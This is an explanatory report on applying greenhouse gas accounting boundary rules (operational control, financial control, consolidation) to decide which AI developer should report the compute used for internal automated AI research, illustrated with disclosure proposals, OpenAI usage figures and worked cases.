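# Greenhouse gas boundary rules as a model for deciding whose compute an AI developer reports

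## What is being reported, and how the greenhouse gas rules are built

Companies that develop advanced AI models use them for a growing part of their own research. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a task in many steps, write code, launch experiments and monitor the training of new models. Several research groups want developers to disclose how much they use AI this way, and the amount of computation it takes is an obvious measure. To report that figure, a developer must first decide which machines count as its own, because it may own some, rent others from cloud companies and share others with investors or partners.

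Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have faced the same problem for more than twenty years, because they too own, lease and share the sources of emissions. Most of them use rules from the GHG Protocol, a standard-setting partnership, which offers three tests for what belongs to a company. The tests can give different results on the same facts.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the computation that AI chips perform. One way to count it is in operations, the individual arithmetic steps, usually written FLOP. Another is in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The two are linked by how fast the chip is and how busy it is:

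operations = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. For illustration, a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and a utilization of 40 percent performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, would take about 69 million accelerator-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 29 days.

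A new chip can do several times as many operations in an hour as an old one, so anyone comparing total chip-hours has to convert them to a common chip type. If chip B does 2.5 times the work of chip A, 1,000 hours on B count as 2,500 hours on A.

Accelerator-hours are probably the better unit for deciding whose compute it is. Each one is spent on a particular machine, which has an owner, an operator and perhaps a tenant. Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are further from the hardware, since a million tokens from a small model take far less computation than a million from a large one. Dollars are further still, because prices can change while the machines do the same work.

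### Which activity, and whose

Internal automated research means AI research and engineering that AI systems do inside a developer, including the experiments they run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and AI can take over parts of every stage. The compute involved falls under three heads:

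- the agents' own inference, meaning the computation a finished model performs when it reads, reasons and writes;
- the experiments that agents launch;
- the training runs that agents manage.

Inference can easily be the smallest of these. An agent might use a few accelerator-hours of inference to write a script that runs on 1,000 accelerators for a day, or 24,000 accelerator-hours.

It is hard to decide which work counts as automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests sorting experiments into those designed primarily by humans and those designed primarily by AI, but a lot of work falls between the two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a post about agent use among the company's staff, reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. *When AI Builds AI* also mentions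 an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models. Someone would have to decide whether automated research includes the later training in those environments or only the work of generating them.

Even when everyone agrees on which activity counts, they can disagree about who should report it. Suppose a developer's agent designs an experiment and runs it on a cluster that a cloud company owns and operates, and the developer pays with credits from an investor. Nobody would dispute that this is automated research, but the accelerator-hours could go into the developer's total, the cloud company's, the investor's, or more than one of them. The greenhouse gas rules address this boundary question.

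### What the disclosure proposals ask for

Five documents from 2026 call for, or at least suggest, some disclosure of how AI developers use compute internally. The first, by Toner and colleagues, came out in January and reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In March, Chan and colleagues published fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI research has become automated. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains a table of questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to the risk reports that new laws in California and New York require. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published 23 policy recommendations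 in response to an open letter. In that letter, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development.

| Proposal | Compute quantity | Intended recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toner and colleagues | Ratio of compute for human-designed experiments to compute for AI-designed ones | Government or public; participants disagreed on which, and on whether to make it mandatory |
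| Chan and colleagues | Distribution of compute across research activities; compute spending as a percentage of all AI research spending | Governments, in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals |
| Charnock and colleagues | Share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, in FLOPs, GPU-hours or tokens, averaged over a month | Public in summary; auditors and regulators for sensitive detail |
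| Delaney and colleagues | Compute spent on experiments that humans designed and coded versus those of AI models; inference spending versus researcher salaries | Regulators, with a public summary |
| IFP | Breakdown of actual compute use by task, from pre-training to commercial inference; ratio for AI-designed versus human-designed experiments | Public, voluntarily |

All five want compute data, mostly as a share or a ratio. Delaney and colleagues and IFP come closest to wanting an absolute amount. Charnock and colleagues, however, do not include compute among the four disclosures they think developers should put first. They worry that a visible shift of compute toward internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research.

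The boundary question gets very little attention. Toner and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues, and IFP all specify their compute quantities without saying whose machines the figure should cover. Charnock and colleagues come close when they define an internally deployed model as one deployed "within labs" to conduct sensitive tasks, but that definition depends on the task, and the model could be running on anybody's hardware. The one task Chan and colleagues list as remaining before companies can report the distribution of compute is developing a system for classifying uses, which also concerns the activity rather than whose hardware it runs on.

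Leaving machines out of a report doesn't change the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed work if both kinds are spread evenly over the machines, but otherwise it can. Suppose AI-designed experiments take 60,000 accelerator-hours in a month, 50,000 of them on rented clusters, while human-designed experiments take 40,000, all on machines the developer owns. The ratio is 1.5 if the developer counts all the machines and 0.25 if it counts only those it owns. Both figures are accurate, but the month's research looks mostly automated in the first report and mostly human in the second.

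Spending measures have a similar weakness. A developer records rent as an expense in the month it pays, usually spreads the cost of purchased chips over several years, and may pay no cash for compute that an investor supplies in exchange for shares.

### What OpenAI has published

US law requires almost none of this disclosure, as IFP points out, so the public knows mainly what developers choose to release. OpenAI has released more than most, and has said that it and other companies should be obliged to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

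In its September post, OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median member of its research organization, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the list prices outside customers pay. The member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. The organization as a whole was getting 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human working time.

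None of these numbers measures compute. The dollar figures value tokens at a retail price and, since they are described as inference, appear to leave out the experiments that the agents launched. Agent-workdays measure how long agents ran, but the number of chips per agent varies, since one chip can serve many agents at once and a large model may need many chips to serve a single agent.

OpenAI reports more directly on hardware in a passage on security restrictions. In the week after it imposed new limits on work with Astra, then its newest class of model, the allocation of GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip) to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. If both percentages are measured from the same week, the other classes together had been using nearly three times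 as many GPUs as Astra in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 2.9). Readers outside OpenAI cannot tell how many GPUs that was.

It is also impossible to tell whose they were. OpenAI sets a boundary around people but not around machines. It defines a researcher as any member of its research organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, and it cautions that its metrics cover most but not all agent use. It mentions that "our available compute" has grown significantly since 2025, but "our" could mean owned, rented, supplied by a partner, or all of these.

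On 18 November, OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which includes a comparison of agent usage with the cost of human labor. Udinmwen (2026) reported two of the sequel's results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*: agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and the heaviest users spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Converting either number into accelerator-hours requires knowing which models the agents used and what hardware those models ran on.

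### How an emissions inventory works

The GHG Protocol dates from 1998, and businesses, governments and campaign groups take part in it. Its conveners are the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies. According to its *Standard Development Plan* (2026), the GHG Protocol published the first edition of its main rulebook, the Corporate Standard, in 2001 and the revised edition in 2004. It added a separate standard for scope 3 emissions in 2011 and guidance on scope 2 in 2015.

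The rules began as a voluntary tool and have since become part of law. The international disclosure standard IFRS S2 requires companies to measure their emissions according to the Corporate Standard, and GHG Protocol counts more than 40 jurisdictions that are adopting IFRS S2 or have proposed to. The rules are appealing as a model for compute partly because many large companies and their auditors already work with them.

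An emissions inventory is a company's account, normally for one year, of the greenhouse gases attributable to it, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company first draws its organizational boundary, the set of entities, operations and assets that count as its own. It then sorts emissions into scopes. Scope 1 is direct emissions from sources inside the boundary, such as the company's own boilers and trucks. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity and other energy the company buys. Scope 3 is all other indirect emissions, such as those from producing the goods it buys and from the use of the products it sells.

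The order matters because the boundary determines the scope. For example, a bakery company might own a stake in a flour mill that burns gas to dry grain. The emissions from that gas are scope 1 if the mill falls inside the bakery's boundary and scope 3 if it falls outside, even though the mill operates the same way in both cases.

The boundary itself depends on which of three consolidation approaches the company uses:

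- Under operational control, a company counts 100 percent of any operation whose operating policies it has the authority to set and carry out.
- Under financial control, it normally counts 100 percent of any operation whose financial and operating policies it has the power to direct in order to gain economic benefit.
- Under equity share, it counts a percentage of each operation equal to its economic interest in it.

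The GHG Protocol wrote these tests for emissions, so applying them to accelerator-hours is an extrapolation, though the mechanics carry over easily enough. A developer that runs a data center in which it has a 30 percent stake would report all of its accelerator-hours under operational control and 30 percent of them under equity share. Below, "reporting developer" means the legal entity or group that must state the figure. "Direct compute" means compute inside that developer's boundary, and "indirect compute" means compute that its research relies on but that falls outside the boundary.

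### The revision under way

The 2004 edition is still in force, but GHG Protocol is rewriting it. A consultation that ran from November 2022 to March 2023 drew more than 1,400 survey responses, 375 of them on the Corporate Standard. Organizational boundaries were among the first topics the working group on that standard took up, and in December 2025 GHG Protocol published an update on the group's progress.

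In September 2025 GHG Protocol announced a partnership with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, to write emissions standards jointly. The partnership covers ISO 14064-1, ISO's standard for organizations' emissions inventories. On 29 July 2026 GHG Protocol replaced its four revision plans with a single plan based on the partnership. It intends to merge the Corporate Standard, the scope 2 guidance, the scope 3 standard and new rules on market instruments into one Corporate Standard, Version 3.0, which it expects to publish jointly with ISO.

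The plan schedules a draft for public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Those dates could slip. GHG Protocol has not decided whether to test the draft in a pilot phase, which would add time, and ISO's committee must approve the text by a two-thirds majority with no more than a quarter of the votes against. Anyone who writes a compute rule on this model before publication will have to copy the 2004 tests or rely on a draft that could still change.

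## Operational control: who runs the machines and who directs the work

More companies set their organizational boundary by operational control than by financial control or equity share, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2025), a set of slides for the experts rewriting the standard. With compute, one company often runs the machines while another decides what they calculate. This makes operational control harder to apply, even though it looks like a natural choice because every data center has an operator.

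### The 2004 definition

Under the current edition, a company has operational control over an operation if it or one of its subsidiaries has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies at the operation". Slides from March by GHG Protocol (2026) give the example of a company that has no equity in an entity but is its appointed operator. All 100,000 tonnes of the entity's scope 1 and scope 2 emissions fall under that company's operational control.

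GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), the December progress update, traces the operational control test to environmental, health and safety reporting, which companies usually do facility by facility. The 2004 text links the test to facilities for which a company holds the operating license. That history probably explains much of the test's popularity. A company that holds the license for a chemical plant often has to report to regulators on that plant anyway, so it has the fuel records and the staff who understand them. A company that only includes the plant in its accounts may have neither. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for July record a working group member's similar point that, under financial control, a company may lack direct access to the primary data for its own scope 1 emissions.

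### The December 2025 draft and its critics

Under the replacement text in the December update, a company has operational control over an operation, an entity or a contractual arrangement if it has, directly or indirectly, "the power or practical ability to direct or implement" the policies, processes or daily activities there, "particularly those that impact the operation's greenhouse gas emissions". Legal ownership and formal authority make no difference. If an arrangement involves several parties, the party with the greatest power or practical ability to direct or implement policies, processes, daily activities or emissions-related decisions has control.

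Most of the changes respond to complaints from companies and other users of the standard, who told GHG Protocol that "full authority" and "operating policies" were ambiguous and hard to apply to varied corporate structures. Read strictly, "full authority" excludes an operator that needs a partner's consent for anything important, even though it may have the "practical ability" to run the place, so a jointly run plant could be left with no controller. "Operating policies" could cover almost anything a site does, so the draft emphasizes activities that affect emissions. The working group added entities to the definition to make clear that the test applies to whole companies as well as single sites. It added the greatest-power rule because the 2004 definition gives little help when several companies are involved in the same operation.

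The Independent Standards Board, which decides on the working group's recommendations, liked the direction. In July 2025, 11 of its 12 members supported it, four of them with minor edits, and one abstained. The working group also mostly approved, but its detailed comments, which GHG Protocol collected in the November slides, are a good deal less comfortable:

- "Greatest power" is subjective, impractical to assess and hard for an auditor to check.
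- The rule has no answer when two parties have equal control.
- A vague definition lets companies play down their own power.
- The reference to emissions adds ambiguity. In a poll of the subgroup on boundaries, a third of the 15 respondents opposed it.

Members also proposed fixes. One was a list of indicators: who pays for the energy, who chooses the equipment, who manages and maintains it, and who introduces the operating policies. Another was for companies with joint control to each count a share, which they could agree on by contract.

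The argument continued into 2026. At a March meeting (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes*, 2026), a member described a case in which one party sets the policies and another manages the daily activities. GHG Protocol's staff replied that all the parties need to use the same consolidation approach, and that the greatest-power paragraph is meant to avoid such ambiguities. That answer doesn't really deal with the case, because two companies can both use operational control and still disagree about which of them has more power. In July another member asked for clearer guidance on situations where a company can delegate its operating duties. By then GHG Protocol was collecting comments on a draft on organizational boundaries that it had shared only with the working group, so the December wording may already have changed.

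### Two readings for compute

An emissions source is a physical thing in a particular place. Whoever runs a boiler usually chooses the fuel, maintains the burner and decides how hard to fire it, so the operator of a facility normally controls its emissions.

Chips are different because a cloud company can keep 100,000 of them powered, cooled and repaired while knowing very little about what they are calculating, and a separate developer can choose every job. Before anyone can apply the operational control test to compute, they have to specify what the company must control. There are two plausible answers, both adapted from GHG Protocol's December draft but not proposed by GHG Protocol itself.

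- **Facility reading.** A company has operational control of compute if it has the greatest power or practical ability to direct the running of the data center and its chips: power, cooling, maintenance, physical security and who gets access. It counts 100 percent of the accelerator-hours on those chips, no matter whose jobs they are.
- **Workload reading.** A company has operational control of compute if it has the greatest power or practical ability to decide what the chips calculate: which jobs start, with what code and data, on how many chips and for how long. It counts 100 percent of the accelerator-hours that those jobs use, no matter who owns or runs the chips.

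The two readings can produce very different totals. Suppose the cloud company runs its 100,000 accelerators for a 30-day month, or 72 million accelerator-hours, and the developer's jobs occupy 60,000 of them throughout. Under the facility reading, the cloud company counts all 72 million hours and the developer counts none. Under the workload reading, the developer counts 43.2 million and the cloud company's other customers count whatever they used of the remaining 28.8 million. A report on internal automated research would include only the hours spent on that research, but the choice of reading determines which company has to calculate them.

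#### The case for the facility reading

The facility reading is closer to the 2004 text, which refers to operations and operating licenses. It is also easier to check, because an inspector can visit a data center, count the racks and read the power meter. If each chip has one operator at a time, the operators' totals can be added without double counting.

GHG Protocol's own discussions lean this way too. In April, GHG Protocol (2026) asked the boundaries subgroup about a tenant who rents one floor of a five-floor office building with central gas heating. The tenant can adjust a thermostat but has no access to the boiler. Under the suggested treatment, which was still open for discussion, the landlord counts the gas as scope 1 and the tenant counts the heat as scope 2. A developer that rents chips is arguably in the tenant's position, because it decides how much to use but somebody else runs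 the equipment. By analogy, the compute would be direct for the cloud company and indirect for the developer.

Customers influence how much a factory produces, but emissions rules don't treat them as its operators. A carmaker that orders 10,000 tonnes of steel causes the mill to burn more coal, but the mill still reports the emissions from that coal as its own.

The operator of a facility usually can't supply the information that the disclosure proposals ask for. A cloud company can see that 60,000 chips are busy, but it would struggle to tell an AI-designed experiment from a human-designed one, or perhaps even from a product serving customers. If compute counted as direct only for the facility's operator, a developer that rents everything would report zero direct compute, even if its agents ran experiments day and night. The hours could still appear as indirect compute, but they might get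 less scrutiny there. Several members of the working group have the same worry about emissions that companies move into scope 3.

#### The case for the workload reading

The workload reading fits the December draft better, because the draft gives special weight to activities that affect the reported quantity. If that quantity is compute for automated research, those activities are choosing experiments, setting their size and stopping the ones that fail, all of which the developer does. At the July meeting, a member argued that the party responsible for reducing emissions from leased assets should ideally be accountable for those emissions. A developer can cut its automated research by launching fewer jobs, but a cloud company can cut it only by turning a customer away.

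The thermostat comparison also has a weakness. The landlord's choice of boiler and fuel greatly affects the emissions from a given amount of heat. A cloud company's choices about cooling and maintenance affect how much electricity an accelerator-hour uses, but have much less effect on how many accelerator-hours an experiment needs. The choice of chip does affect that number, though converting to a common chip type removes most of the effect.

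The biggest problem with the workload reading is that it could count too many people as operators. Someone who types a question into a chatbot decides, in a sense, what some chips calculate, but nobody would say that person operates a data center. One fix is to require that the controlling company choose the program as well as the input. This would exclude chatbot users, who supply only the input, but include a developer that runs its own training code on rented chips. Some services will still be hard to classify.

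The greatest-power rule is also hard to apply here. A cloud company can shut off every job on its machines but may have no say in which jobs run, while the developer chooses its jobs but lacks the power to shut off everything on the machines. The draft has no method for comparing these two kinds of power. An adapted rule would have to specify which kind counts, as the two readings above do.

For a report on automated research, the workload reading seems the better counterpart to control over emissions, mainly because the company that directs the work is usually the only one that knows whether that work is automated research. The facility operator's total is still useful as a check.

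### Four cases

The table shows which company would have operational control in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Facility reading | Workload reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own site, run by a contractor | Developer or contractor, depending on the contract | Developer |
| Cloud company's cluster that runs only the developer's jobs | Cloud company | Developer |
| Managed training service whose provider schedules the jobs | Provider | Usually the developer |
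| One firm's AI agent launching jobs on another firm's account | Whoever runs the machines | Usually the firm that directs the agent |

#### The developer's own site

Suppose a developer owns a data center and pays a contractor to handle power, cooling and repairs. Under the 2004 wording, neither may have full authority, since the developer introduces the policies and the contractor implements them. The December draft uses "direct or implement", so both could qualify, and the greatest-power rule would decide between them. A developer that writes the procedures and can replace the contractor at short notice should be the one with operational control.

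However, if the contractor has a long contract and follows its own procedures, it starts to look like the appointed operator in the March slides. The developer's chips would then drop out of its direct compute even though its research had not changed. The November slides list this kind of outsourcing as a loophole in operational control, and as a reason some people gave for abolishing the approach. The workload reading closes the loophole in this case, because a technician who replaces a failed chip doesn't decide which experiment runs on the new one.

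#### A cluster with one customer

Here the cloud company owns and runs the machines, but only the developer's jobs run on them, so the two readings conflict directly. The working group's suggested indicators don't help much. The cloud company probably pays the electricity bill, at least initially, and maintains the equipment. The developer may have specified the chips. The cloud company introduces policies for the building, and the developer introduces policies for the jobs. An auditor who added up the indicators would probably pick the cloud company, but three of the four concern energy and equipment, as one would expect from a list written for emissions.

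Exclusive use of the cluster shows whose jobs ran on it but not who chose them or could have stopped them, so it is not quite the same as control. If the cloud company selected and launched the experiments under a research contract, it would have control under both readings, even if every result went to the developer. The arrangement may also be a lease, which has its own tests. GHG Protocol has yet to deal with the general problem. At the July meeting, a member asked about assets that have an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user, and the staff postponed such cases until the group has agreed on an overall approach to leases. Guidance on co-locations, which are data centers where several companies keep their machines, is also still to come.

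#### A managed training service

Suppose a developer uploads its code and data and requests 2,000 chips for ten days, or 480,000 accelerator-hours. The provider decides when the job starts and which machines it uses, and restarts it after a hardware failure. This is close to the case from the March meeting, in which one party sets the policies and another manages the daily activities. Under the facility reading, the provider clearly has control because it runs the machines. Under the workload reading, the developer should have control, since scheduling affects when and where the 480,000 hours are used but has little effect on the total.

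The answer changes if the developer supplies only data and a target score, and the provider's software tries models until one reaches the target. In that case the provider chooses the program and, within the budget, the number of hours. In some services between these two, each side makes about half of the important choices. The objection about equal control applies fully to those services, and a rule would need a default. Assigning the hours to the customer seems sensible if the purpose is to track AI research, because the customer at least knows what the model is for.

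#### An agent on someone else's account

In the last arrangement, firm A supplies an AI agent for a research program, and firm B gives it access to B's cloud account. Overnight, the agent launches 200 experiments that no person at either firm specifically requested. The agent is not a legal entity and can't file a report, so a company has to report the hours. Under the facility reading, that company is the cloud provider, or B if B runs its own machines.

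Under the workload reading, control depends on who directs the agent. If B's researchers set the agent's task, cap its budget and can withdraw its access, A has only supplied a tool and B controls the experiments. If A's staff give the instructions and B has only lent its account, A has control. The words "directly or indirectly" in the December draft fit this situation well, and the name on the account shouldn't matter. If a joint committee gives the agent a broad goal and leaves it to work out the rest, neither firm clearly has the greatest power. The proposal that companies with joint control each count a share under a contract looks like the most workable answer there.

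Suppose the agent's own inference runs on A's servers while B gives the instructions, as with an ordinary commercial service. Under the narrower version of the workload reading, B doesn't control this compute because it supplies only the input to A's program. A controls it, but for A it is a sale to a customer, not internal research. The inference that drove B's automated research would therefore be missing from both firms' direct figures, and B would have to report it as indirect compute.

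### Evidence of control

At the March meeting, a subgroup member said that a company's operational control is hard to show without something like proof of ownership. Control of workloads may be somewhat easier to show because large clusters keep detailed records of who ran what.

The best evidence is probably the scheduler, the software that holds jobs in a queue and assigns them to chips. Its permission settings show who can submit a job, move it up the queue, interrupt it or cancel it. These rights come close to being the "practical ability" in the December draft. The scheduler's logs also supply the quantity:

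direct compute = sum, over the jobs a company controls, of chips × hours × chip-type factor

The chip-type factor converts each job to a common type of chip. Scheduler logs are weaker evidence when a developer has a cluster to itself, because it often runs its own scheduler and so produces the records that support its own report. The cloud company's billing data can partially check them. If the bill covers 43.2 million accelerator-hours and the logs add up to 38 million, the developer should be able to explain the other 5.2 million, which might be idle time or jobs it left out.

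Contract terms show powers that nobody has used yet, which logs would not record. The relevant terms cover who may decide what runs, whether the provider may pause jobs or take back capacity, who selects the hardware, and whether either side can inspect the other's records. A contract might conflict with how the scheduler works, for example by giving the provider a right to approve every job when it has no technical means of seeing them. The December draft disregards formal authority, so in such a case the scheduler should count for more than the contract.

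Account ownership is weaker evidence because the account holder is responsible for the bill but might be a parent company, a reseller or an investor with no say in the research. With agents, it is more useful to know who issued the login credentials, who set the spending limit and who can revoke access.

Job-level records would also help when control changes partway through a year. A member raised this problem in March, and GHG Protocol replied that the subgroup had not discussed it yet. For compute, the solution seems fairly simple. If a developer takes over a cluster on 1 October, it reports the hours its jobs use from that date, and whoever directed the earlier work reports the earlier hours.

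## Financial control: subsidiaries, parent companies and consolidated accounts

Scheduler logs and contracts can show who directs a job, but someone has to interpret them. Financial control instead starts from consolidated financial statements, which most large companies already produce. These combine a parent company's accounts with those of the companies it controls. GHG Protocol's latest drafts would use these statements alone to determine financial control, and would recommend this approach over operational control.

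### The two definitions

The 2004 test of financial control is based on power over an operation's financial and operating policies. Economic substance takes precedence over legal ownership, so a company can have financial control with less than half of the shares. Potential voting rights, such as options to buy more shares, also count, whether the company or another party holds them.

*Control Approach*, the accounting firm Deloitte's guide to the current rules, gives two ways for a company to demonstrate financial control of an operation. Either the company keeps the majority of the risks and rewards of the operation's assets, or it includes the operation in its consolidated financial statements.

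The December 2025 draft from GHG Protocol keeps consolidation as the only test of financial control. A company has financial control of the entities it consolidates in its financial statements, and no others. The working group considered writing the rules of several accounting systems into the standard, or picking one system for every company. It preferred to have each company follow the accounting standard it already uses, partly so that GHG Protocol won't have to rewrite its definition when accounting rules change.

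The new definition is simpler but can give a different answer. Deloitte mentions that a company may have financial control over some entities it is not required to consolidate. If such an entity owned a cluster of AI chips, the cluster's accelerator-hours would be direct compute for the controlling developer under the 2004 definition and indirect compute under the draft. Accounting consolidation also doesn't always depend on control, so members of the subgroup on boundaries suggested at a September 2025 meeting that "financial statements approach" might be a better name, according to GHG Protocol's minutes.

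The draft is part of a package that would require companies to set their boundaries by control. It would recommend financial control but let companies use operational control if they explained their choice. GHG Protocol's *ISB Meeting 15 Minutes* (2025) record majority support for the package among Independent Standards Board members that October.

### How a company decides what to consolidate

Consolidated accounts treat a parent and its subsidiaries as a single company. Accountants add up the companies' assets, debts, revenue and costs, then remove any transactions between them. If a cloud subsidiary rents chips to a sister laboratory for $200 million, the group's accounts show neither the revenue nor the expense. Similarly, a group's compute total would count the hours on those chips once, even though they appear in both subsidiaries' records.

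A company usually consolidates another because it holds most of the votes. With 60 percent, it can normally choose the board and, through the board, set budgets and policies. Votes are a less reliable sign of control when ownership is scattered or when contracts put somebody else in charge, and accounting standards have further tests for these situations.

IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on consolidation, has three conditions, all of which a company must meet:

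- **Power.** It has rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the other company's returns.
- **Variable returns.** It stands to gain or lose depending on how the other company performs.
- **A link between them.** It can use its power to affect its own returns. A fund manager who makes decisions for clients in exchange for a normal fee would usually fail this condition.

Suppose a developer holds 48 percent of the votes in a company that runs AI experiments. Thousands of shareholders hold the rest, none has more than 1 percent, and they have no agreement to vote together. In a very similar case in the IFRS 10 guidance, the large shareholder has control because the others are too dispersed to outvote it. The developer would therefore consolidate the company. If the company used 30 million accelerator-hours on automated research, the developer would count all 30 million.

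US accounting rules normally require a company to hold a majority of the votes in an entity before consolidating it, but they have a separate test for variable interest entities. These are, roughly, entities whose shareholders have put in too little money to keep them going without further support, or lack the usual powers and risks of ownership. Votes are a poor guide to control in such cases, so a company must consolidate the entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits.

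This test could matter a lot for AI, because data centers are expensive and companies often finance them through separate entities. For example, a new entity might buy $5 billion of chips with $4.9 billion in loans and $100 million from shareholders. A developer might own none of the shares but guarantee most of the loans and decide when to upgrade the chips, whom to rent them to and when to sell them. The developer would probably have to consolidate the entity, and the hours on the entity's chips would then fall within the developer's boundary.

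Now suppose an independent manager makes those decisions and the developer gives no guarantee. The developer probably wouldn't consolidate the entity, even if its agents ran every experiment on the chips. The accounting test concerns power over what the entity earns or loses, and that can depend much more on rental terms and resale prices than on which experiments the chips run. (The developer might still have to record its rental contract as a lease, which is a separate question.)

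### Subsidiaries with outside owners

A company that consolidates a subsidiary counts 100 percent of the subsidiary's emissions, even if outsiders own part of it. In Deloitte's worked example, company A owns all of company B, B owns 90 percent of company C, and C owns 80 percent of company D. A's economic interest in D is 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8), but A counts all of D's emissions because it controls every company in the chain. The 2004 edition makes an exception for joint ventures under joint financial control, where each partner counts only its share.

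If D used 10 million accelerator-hours on automated research, A would report all 10 million. The December draft also recommends that a company separately show how much of such a figure corresponds to its own interest and how much to outside owners' interests. A would show 7.2 million hours for itself and 2.8 million for the outside owners.

Counting all of D's compute makes sense because the outside owners' claim on 28 percent of its profits doesn't give them 28 percent of its chips or the power to stop 28 percent of its experiments. A regulator who saw only the 7.2 million figure would underestimate how much research A can direct. The split is still useful, mainly because an outside owner may report part of the same compute.

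Accounting rules generally let an investment fund that qualifies as an investment entity record the companies it controls at their current value instead of consolidating them. When GHG Protocol asked the working group in July 2026 whether the draft definition was good enough for investment entities, 26 of 38 members said it was, none opposed it and 12 abstained. A member had objected that emissions would move from scopes 1 and 2 to the investment category of scope 3, and GHG Protocol's staff acknowledged that they might be less prominent there. Another member pointed out that many private equity firms don't qualify as investment entities, so the effect may be smaller than it appears.

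By the same logic, a fund that owned 90 percent of an AI developer could report no direct compute. This would matter a great deal if the law applied only to the company at the top, but not much if the developer also had to report.

### When the developer is itself a subsidiary

A parent company's consolidated accounts include its subsidiaries, but a subsidiary's accounts don't include its parent or sister companies. The December draft covers both single entities and consolidated groups, so it can't be used to determine whether the laboratory or the group should report. A disclosure law would have to specify which of them is the reporting developer.

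Financial accounts can make it easier to draw a boundary around a whole corporate group than around its AI laboratory. The consolidated boundary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes the Google DeepMind laboratory, along with Google's other research teams, its cloud business and the self-driving car company Waymo. It is harder to use the accounts to separate out the laboratory, because Google formed it in 2023 by combining an internal team, Google Brain, with DeepMind, a British company it had bought in 2014. The British subsidiary's accounts might cover only part of the laboratory.

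The group total has the opposite problem, since it can hide what the laboratory is doing. The figures below are invented and are given in millions of accelerator-hours of automated research.

| Unit | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI laboratory | 5 | 10 |
| All other units | 40 | 36 |
| Group total | 45 | 46 |

The group total rises by about 2 percent while the laboratory's use doubles. If the laboratory trains the group's most capable models, the doubling is probably the most important fact in the table, but the bottom row alone doesn't show it.

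A report that covers only the laboratory can leave out research it relies on. The AI developer xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX has also bought the coding tool Cursor. If SpaceX holds them as sister companies, xAI's consolidated boundary doesn't include Cursor. Suppose xAI's agents spend 10 million accelerator-hours on research for its next model, and Cursor's agents spend 4 million finding better ways to train coding models, which xAI also uses. xAI could accurately report 10 million hours, even though 14 million hours of automated research had contributed to the model. If SpaceX then moved Cursor into xAI, xAI's total would rise by 4 million hours with no additional computing.

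The best solution is probably for the top parent company to report the group total and a separate figure for each unit that does AI research. Large listed companies already break down their revenue and profit by business segment in their financial reports. A compute rule would need its own definition of a unit, though, because segments follow how managers run the business, and a group could make its laboratory part of a much larger segment. The group would also have to report how much research the units do for each other. Otherwise readers could see that Cursor used 4 million hours but not that xAI benefited from them.

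### IFRS S2 and ESRS E1

Under climate disclosure rules, the group that publishes the climate report is generally the same group that publishes the financial statements, but the rules can allow its emissions figures to cover a different set of operations. GHG Protocol notes that IFRS S2 lets a company choose equity share, financial control or operational control as the basis for its emissions boundary.

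IFRS S2 reduces the resulting confusion by requiring companies to split their scope 1 and scope 2 emissions between the consolidated group and other companies they have invested in. Some readers thought a similar provision in the draft standard would override the Corporate Standard's boundary, but the standard setter's staff said it wouldn't, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The staff intended companies to measure emissions under the Corporate Standard and then break the result down.

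The European standard on climate reporting, ESRS E1, used to be less flexible. The original version required companies to set their reporting boundaries by financial control, and GHG Protocol's staff understood it to require separate reporting on operations over which companies had only operational control. The European Commission dropped this approach in a revision dated 3 July 2026.

Accounts of the revision differ on which options companies now have. ESG Today's *European Commission Adopts Finalized Corporate Sustainability Reporting Standards* describes a choice between financial and operational control, intended to bring the European rules closer to the international ones. BDO's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs*, from a network of accounting firms, describes the same two options but cautions that the general requirements in another standard, ESRS 1, may limit the choice. Frank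 Bold's *Revised EU sustainability reporting standards adopted*, a critical account by a public-interest law organization, lists equity share as a third option. A company that wanted to use equity share would have to check the legal text.

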